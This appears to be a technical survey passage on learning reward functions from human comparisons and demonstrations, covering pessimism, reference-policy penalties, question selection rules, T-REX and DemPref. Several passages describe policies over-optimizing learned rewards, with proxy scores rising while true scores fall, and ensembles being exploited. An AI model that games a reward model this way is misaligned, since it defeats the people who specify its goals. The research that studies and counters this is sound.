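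In the earlier inequality, pessimism removes the second bracket, because a deliberately low value doesn't overestimate the chosen policy. This leaves only the amount by which it underestimates the best one. The data then have to cover only one good policy, rather than every policy the program might choose. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this condition single-policy coverage. However, a pessimistic program will miss an excellent route that hardly appears in the data. Zhu and colleagues also assume that the right features are known, so their guarantee wouldn't cover a reward that omits the laboratory. They say that the method may not be directly usable with a neural network, and they regard a penalty for leaving the reference policy as a practical substitute.

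### Staying near the reference policy

That penalty doesn't need to know where the reward model is wrong. It assumes that the reference policy rarely does anything terrible, and that the learned utility doesn't overestimate terrible behaviour by too much. In the route example, D becomes more likely than B when

learned utility of D − learned utility of B > β · log(reference probability of B / reference probability of D)

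D's learned utility is 1 higher than B's, and B is 300 times as common as D under the reference policy, so this happens when β falls below about 0.18. If the reference policy took D in 3% of runs and B in 30%, it would happen below about 0.43. If D's learned utility were 20 instead of 5, the penalty would have to be 16 times as heavy to prevent it. The right β can't be calculated from the comparisons, because they don't identify which high scores are mistakes.

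Gao and colleagues found that the penalty only stopped the optimization earlier. The gold score at a given distance from the initial policy was the same with or without it, though they warn that this could depend on the training settings. Coste and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty is more useful when added to an ensemble.

If the penalty amounts to early stopping, we still have to decide when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a stopping rule that treats reward functions as directions in space and assumes a known upper limit on the angle between the learned reward and the true one. Training stops before the return could decrease under any reward function within that angle of the learned one. This is safe but can sacrifice a lot of return, since further training would still have increased the return under most of those reward functions.

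The rule needs a limit on the angle between the learned and true rewards, but an accurate fit doesn't guarantee one. For the four routes, the learned utility predicts 99.7% of the comparisons. Yet after subtracting the average from each set of utilities, the learned and true rewards are about 134° apart, which means they point in largely opposite directions.

### What happens to the 2013 premise

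Wirth and Fürnkranz argued that only two problems are new, assuming that ordinary reinforcement learning can find a good policy once it has a reward function. The experiments support this assumption if it is taken literally. Tien and colleagues' robots were very good at earning the learned reward, and Gao and colleagues' proxy scores kept rising long after the gold scores had begun to fall.

Fitting a utility function and optimizing a policy against it can't be designed separately. One researcher can't simply fit the function, check it on new comparisons, and give it to another to optimize, because how accurate it has to be, and on which trajectories, depends on how far the optimization will move the policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats every reward as correct, which is appropriate when the reward defines the task. A learned utility is only an estimate, so the optimization method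 also has to account for its uncertainty, limit how far the policy moves from the data, or determine when to ask the person again. The techniques for this mostly come from existing fields, so it may not count as a third new problem alongside fitting and optimization.

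## Choosing comparisons and adding demonstrations

When a learned utility function stops being reliable, a program can ask the person for more comparisons. Akrour reports in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (2024) that raters in Christiano and colleagues' experiments needed only three to five seconds per answer. But Bıyık, Losey and colleagues point out in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (2021) that a choice between two options contains at most one bit of information.

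A perfect answer provides one bit, which can halve a list of candidates, so ten such answers could pick out one utility function from 1,024. Real answers contain much less information. For example, suppose the program knows that two trajectories differ in utility by 1, but not which is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person picks the better one 73% of the time, so the answer contains 0.16 bits. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimate in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that one person provides a few hundred bits per hour.

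A question with more possible answers can yield more information. Ranking three trajectories has six possible outcomes and so gives up to 2.6 bits, while picking the best of five gives up to 2.3. In a simulation in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), a program learned about equally fast from either kind of question.

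### What comparisons have cost

The number of comparisons varies greatly between experiments. The figures for the classic tasks and for chess come from Wirth and colleagues' 2017 survey.

| Task | Comparisons | Who or what answered |
|---|---|---|
| Classic control tasks and small grids | 5 to 40 | mostly a program |
| Simulated robots (Christiano and colleagues) | 700 | people |
| Atari games (Christiano and colleagues) | 5,500 | people |
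| Atari games (Ibarz and colleagues) | 1,100 to 6,800 | mostly a program |
| Road network and firefighting (Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues) | 7,000 and 10,000 per value | a program |
| Chess | 2.12 million | annotators of published games |

The chess program had only 15 features to weigh, so the size of its utility function can't explain the millions of comparisons. The annotations were noisy, and nobody had chosen the positions to teach a program. Unlike the chess program, the neural networks in the middle rows have to learn which features matter as well as how much.

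Akrour estimates that current methods with deep networks need more than 500 comparisons, orders of magnitude more than older methods that choose their questions actively. That is probably too many for a farmer who wants personal advice on planting, watering and fertilizing, the application Akrour is working on. Christiano and colleagues divided the comparisons among several raters, but this makes sense only if the raters all want the same thing. Language models need even more comparisons. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it took about 2,000 before a reward model did much better than chance.

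### Which question should come next?

A program can reduce these costs by choosing its questions well. Suppose the robot with the cup knows that a unit of speed is worth 1 to its owner, and considers three penalties for a spill possible:

| Penalty | Probability | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 30% | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 50% | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |

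Route B has the highest expected utility, 2, compared with 0.7 for A and 1 for C. Suppose the robot can ask one question and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the owner makes no mistakes. There are three main rules for choosing the question.

**Disagreement.** The program keeps several utility functions, often an ensemble of networks, and uses each one to predict the answer. If a fraction p of them predict that the first option wins, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* uses this formula to choose questions from a fixed dataset.

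**Expected change in belief.** For each possible answer, the program calculates how much its probabilities would change, then averages these changes over the answers. Wilson and colleagues used such a rule in 2012. The change is called information gain when it is measured in bits.

**Expected utility of selection.** In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues adapted this rule from work by Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) on finding out people's preferences. Their version compares a new trajectory with the best one so far and asks how good the winner is likely to be:

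P(new one wins) × (its expected utility if it wins) + P(old one wins) × (its expected utility if it wins)

For the three possible questions, the rules give these scores:

| Question | Disagreement | Information gain | Expected utility of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.16 | 0.72 bits | 2.1 |
| A or C? | 0.25 | 1 bit | 1.45 |
| B or C? | 0 | 0 bits | 2 |

Disagreement and information gain both favour "A or C?", because it splits the possibilities evenly. But the answer can't change what the robot does. If the owner prefers A, that rules out the largest penalty and raises A's expected utility to 1.9, which is still less than B's. Expected utility of selection favours "A or B?", because there is a one in five chance that the owner picks A, in which case the robot switches routes and gains 0.5.

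Both choices are reasonable because they serve different purposes. If route B closes next week, the robot will need information about how A compares with C, which the answer to "A or B?" probably won't provide. Information gain therefore suits preference-based inverse reinforcement learning, where the utility function should remain useful elsewhere. Expected utility of selection suits preference-based apprenticeship learning, where the robot only needs a good policy for the building it is in.

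Another approach is to draw two utility functions at random from the current belief, find the best policy for each, and ask the person to compare the results. In the example, the person would compare A with B 32% of the time and two runs along the same route otherwise. Akrour notes that this approach is guaranteed to find the preferred policy but requires solving a reinforcement learning problem between questions, which is hard with deep networks.

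The simplest rule, disagreement, has had mixed results with deep networks. Christiano and colleagues sampled many pairs of clips and showed people the pairs on which their ensemble disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it worsened results on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that it was no better than random choice and slowed training, so they chose clips at random.

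Akrour doubts that the spread among three networks captures the real uncertainty, and thinks the rule explores too much because a program doesn't need a utility that is equally accurate for everything. In 2024, Hu and colleagues went to the other extreme and picked random pairs from only the most recent trajectories, using a single reward network. Their method beat those they compared it with, although Akrour suspects that people would find such similar trajectories hard to rank. Another risk is that comparisons of mostly good behaviour can produce a good policy but a poor reward function, as McKinney and colleagues found in their experiments.

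### Questions that people can answer

A question whose answer would be informative can be too hard for a person to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether 24.9 mph is better than 25.1 would divide the range in half, but nobody could feel the difference.

They found this flaw in a popular rule called volume removal, which favours questions whose answers the program considers equally likely. They prove that showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score under this rule, because the person would pick each copy half the time. Information gain avoids the problem by subtracting the person's own uncertainty:

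information gain = (uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the person's utility function)

This is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for two identical trajectories, and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for a question that divides the possibilities evenly and that everyone could answer with certainty.

In simulations of four tasks, information gain learned the reward faster than volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues also tested both rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. Participants found the information gain questions easier on every task, and on the simulated tasks they preferred the resulting behaviour. Such tests with people are valuable because most of the evidence in this field comes from programs that answer according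 to the assumed model.

The same paper has the program stop asking questions once no question's information gain exceeds its cost, such as the time it takes to answer. This is sensible if the aim is to learn the reward, but it would still let the cup robot ask "A or C?", whose answer gives a full bit of information and makes no difference to the robot's route.

Researchers now use similar ideas for language models. According to *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), ensembles can select comparisons from a fixed pool of answers, or reward a policy for producing behaviour on which the ensemble disagrees. The paper's own method uses disagreement in training instead. One model writes the competing answer, and the other learns to avoid answers on which the ensemble is easy to exploit.

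*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a procedure in which several AI judges score at least two answers to every prompt, and the program trains on the prompts where the judges differ most. Prompts that cause disagreement may also be harder or produce longer answers, so the procedure includes a useful control group of prompts that have the same spread of initial scores but aren't selected for disagreement. The judges' average score decides which answer wins, so the procedure tests whether disagreement is a good way to choose training data, but not how many human judgments it could save.

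### Exploring the building and exploring the owner

All these rules choose among trajectories that the program already has or can produce. In 2013 Wirth and Fürnkranz treated producing trajectories as a mostly familiar problem, but the program has to divide its runs between exploring the environment and exploring the person's preferences.

Suppose a delivery robot can make 100 runs a day and must divide them between learning how often it slips on a ramp and learning whether its owner prefers the ramp to the lift. Estimating how often it slips may take 50 runs up the ramp, but those runs look almost the same to the owner, so comparing them reveals almost nothing about what the owner wants. One run by each route might be enough to learn which the owner prefers, but those two runs provide little information about how slippery the ramp is.

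Most algorithms use the same randomness to search for a policy and to choose what to show the person, but those of Akrour and colleagues use a separate criterion to choose what to show. This saves comparisons, but preparing each question can take many new trajectories. If the program fully optimizes a policy for its current utility function before asking, it may use hundreds of runs on a utility function that the next answer shows to be wrong. Asking earlier avoids this waste but takes more of the person's time. The right balance depends on whether runs or the person's time is harder to get, and Wirth and colleagues complain that many algorithms ignore this difference.

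A program can also explore before requesting any comparisons. Akrour describes a 2021 method by Lee and colleagues that first rewards the program for reaching states unlike those it has already seen. The first comparisons then cover more varied behaviour, and the method needed fewer comparisons on several simulated walking tasks. But varied behaviour isn't always relevant to the task, since a robot can fall over in many different ways without ever taking a step.

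### Demonstrations as a starting policy

In some tasks, a program is very unlikely to stumble on any behaviour worth comparing. This was true of three of the nine Atari games that Ibarz and colleagues used, and they used human demonstrations to overcome the problem. The program first learned to imitate the demonstrations. It then learned from comparisons of its own clips, much as Christiano and colleagues' program did, while continuing to train on the demonstrations. In most runs, a separate program made the comparisons using the true score.

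In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress. In Q\*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. Using only a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single game, still helped a good deal.

Adding comparisons to demonstrations also improved on pure imitation in at least seven of the nine games, and in two of them the program did better than people. But combining the two sometimes hurt performance. In Enduro, a racing game, the demonstrator played relatively poorly, and the program did better without the demonstrations. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made the policy much worse than imitation, unless the program also generated extra comparisons in which a clip from a demonstration was always preferred to one of its own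 early clips. This method treats demonstrations as implicit comparisons, so how well it works depends on the demonstrator's skill.

### Demonstrations as a first guess at the reward

Palan and colleagues used demonstrations for inference rather than exploration. Their method, DemPref, starts with a Bayesian belief about the weights w of known features. After a demonstration τ, the probability of each set of weights is proportional to

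exp(β · w·ψ(τ))

where ψ(τ) is the list of feature totals and β is the demonstrator's assumed reliability. The program then refines this belief with comparisons. The idea is that a demonstration quickly locates the right region, while comparisons are better at settling the details.

The formula simplifies Jeon and colleagues' version, in which the program also divides by a sum over all the trajectories the person could have chosen. This sum depends on the weights, so leaving it out loses information. If the owner of the cup robot demonstrates route B, with a speed of 2 and no spills, the result of the simplified formula depends only on the value of speed. It doesn't account for the owner passing up the faster route A, which is the evidence that spills matter.

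Even so, the first guess helped considerably in simulations. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the program's estimate of the weights was as accurate as after 20 to 35 comparisons without a demonstration, depending on the task. Three demonstrations were not always better than one. On a robot arm that is hard to control, the extra demonstrations were poor and concentrated the estimate in the wrong range of weights, though the result was still better than with no demonstrations. Keeping the demonstration as an option in later questions, and replacing it whenever the person preferred something else, also helped, especially when the original was bad.

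Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that learned from a single demonstration and 15 comparisons. Most people preferred the second system and thought the robot did the task better with it. With demonstrations alone, the robot often made no attempt to reach the target because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. But people did not find the combined system easier to use, and several complained about the wait of about 45 seconds for each question.

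Bıyık and colleagues extended this work and argued that demonstrations should come before comparisons, because a demonstration contains the same information whenever it arrives, but a program can ask better questions after seeing one. This is clearly right for a single question but less certain for a series, because the program picks each question without planning ahead, and the best question now may lead to worse ones later. In their simulations, starting with demonstrations was consistently better, but only by a small amount.

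### Learning from ranked failures

The methods above need either a reasonably good demonstration or a person who keeps answering questions. T-REX, introduced by Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, needs neither. It takes a set of imperfect attempts ranked from worst to best, fits a reward network to the ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, and then trains a policy on that reward without anyone comparing the new policy's behavior.

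For three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible, the attempts came from successive stages of another program's training. In the hardest tests, T-REX was given only the worst 9 or 12 of them. Twelve ranked attempts contain 66 pairs, too few to train a network, so T-REX cut the attempts into pieces of 50 steps and labeled pieces of better attempts as better than pieces of worse ones. These labels are often wrong for individual pieces, but the method provided 5,000 training examples without more human work.

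The resulting policies often performed more than twice as well as the best attempt in the data, both on these tasks and on Atari games. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator seem nearly optimal, so it tends to reproduce the demonstrator's level. A ranking shows what counts as improvement, and it rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would score all attempts equally. T-REX even worked when attempts were ranked by the order in which a learner made them, on the assumption that the learner was improving.

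Extrapolation works only if the trend continues, though. In the thermostat example, the first comparisons suggested that warmer is always better, and T-REX would get no later comparisons to correct that mistake. The robot tasks couldn't reveal this weakness because running faster is always better in them.

### Has anyone answered the 2017 call?

Wirth and colleagues called for principled ways to combine comparisons, ratings and demonstrations, and suggested using inverse reinforcement learning to get a first utility function that comparisons could refine. Kupcsik and colleagues had already found in 2015 that a robot learned to hand over a bottle better from comparisons and ratings together than from only one of them. DemPref followed the suggestion about demonstrations almost exactly. Its Bayesian approach is principled because every piece of feedback updates the same belief, and Skalse and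 colleagues' theorem on combining data gives a theoretical reason to use more than one source. But people still have to judge how far to trust each source, and misjudging this can cause problems, as with the poor demonstrations on the robot arm.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) use comparisons and demonstrations for different purposes, so they do not have to weigh one against the other. They assume that people agree on what a value such as sustainability means but differ in how much they care about it. The program first learns a reward function for each value from comparisons, then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer from a person's behaviour how much weight that person gives each value. Comparisons come first, the reverse of the order in DemPref, because optimal behaviour reveals little about how the worse options rank, and the program needs those rankings to combine the values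 correctly.

The method was tested in two simulations. In one, a firefighter balances professional caution against saving as many people as possible. The program predicted which of two trajectories the firefighter would prefer more than 99% of the time, and the weights it inferred were within 0.002 of the true ones. In the other, drivers choose routes through a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but did not always recover their weights. One driver gave the three values weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the program inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Faster roads also used less fuel, so drivers who cared about time chose the same routes as drivers who cared about fuel. The inferred weights still predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between random trajectories.

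The experiment's conditions were favourable, because each comparison gave the exact amount by which one trajectory was better, and the program learned from the exact frequencies of the simulated person's actions instead of a limited number of demonstrations. The experiment used 7,000 random comparisons for each value, although four well-chosen trajectories would have been enough in principle for the road rewards, which depended on only three features. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave active learning to future work.

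Dividing the work also means that comparisons can't correct the weights learned from behaviour. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. In DemPref, later comparisons could correct a first guess based on someone's own driving. In the 2026 method, the weights come only from behaviour, so the program would learn how the person drives even if they want the car to drive differently.
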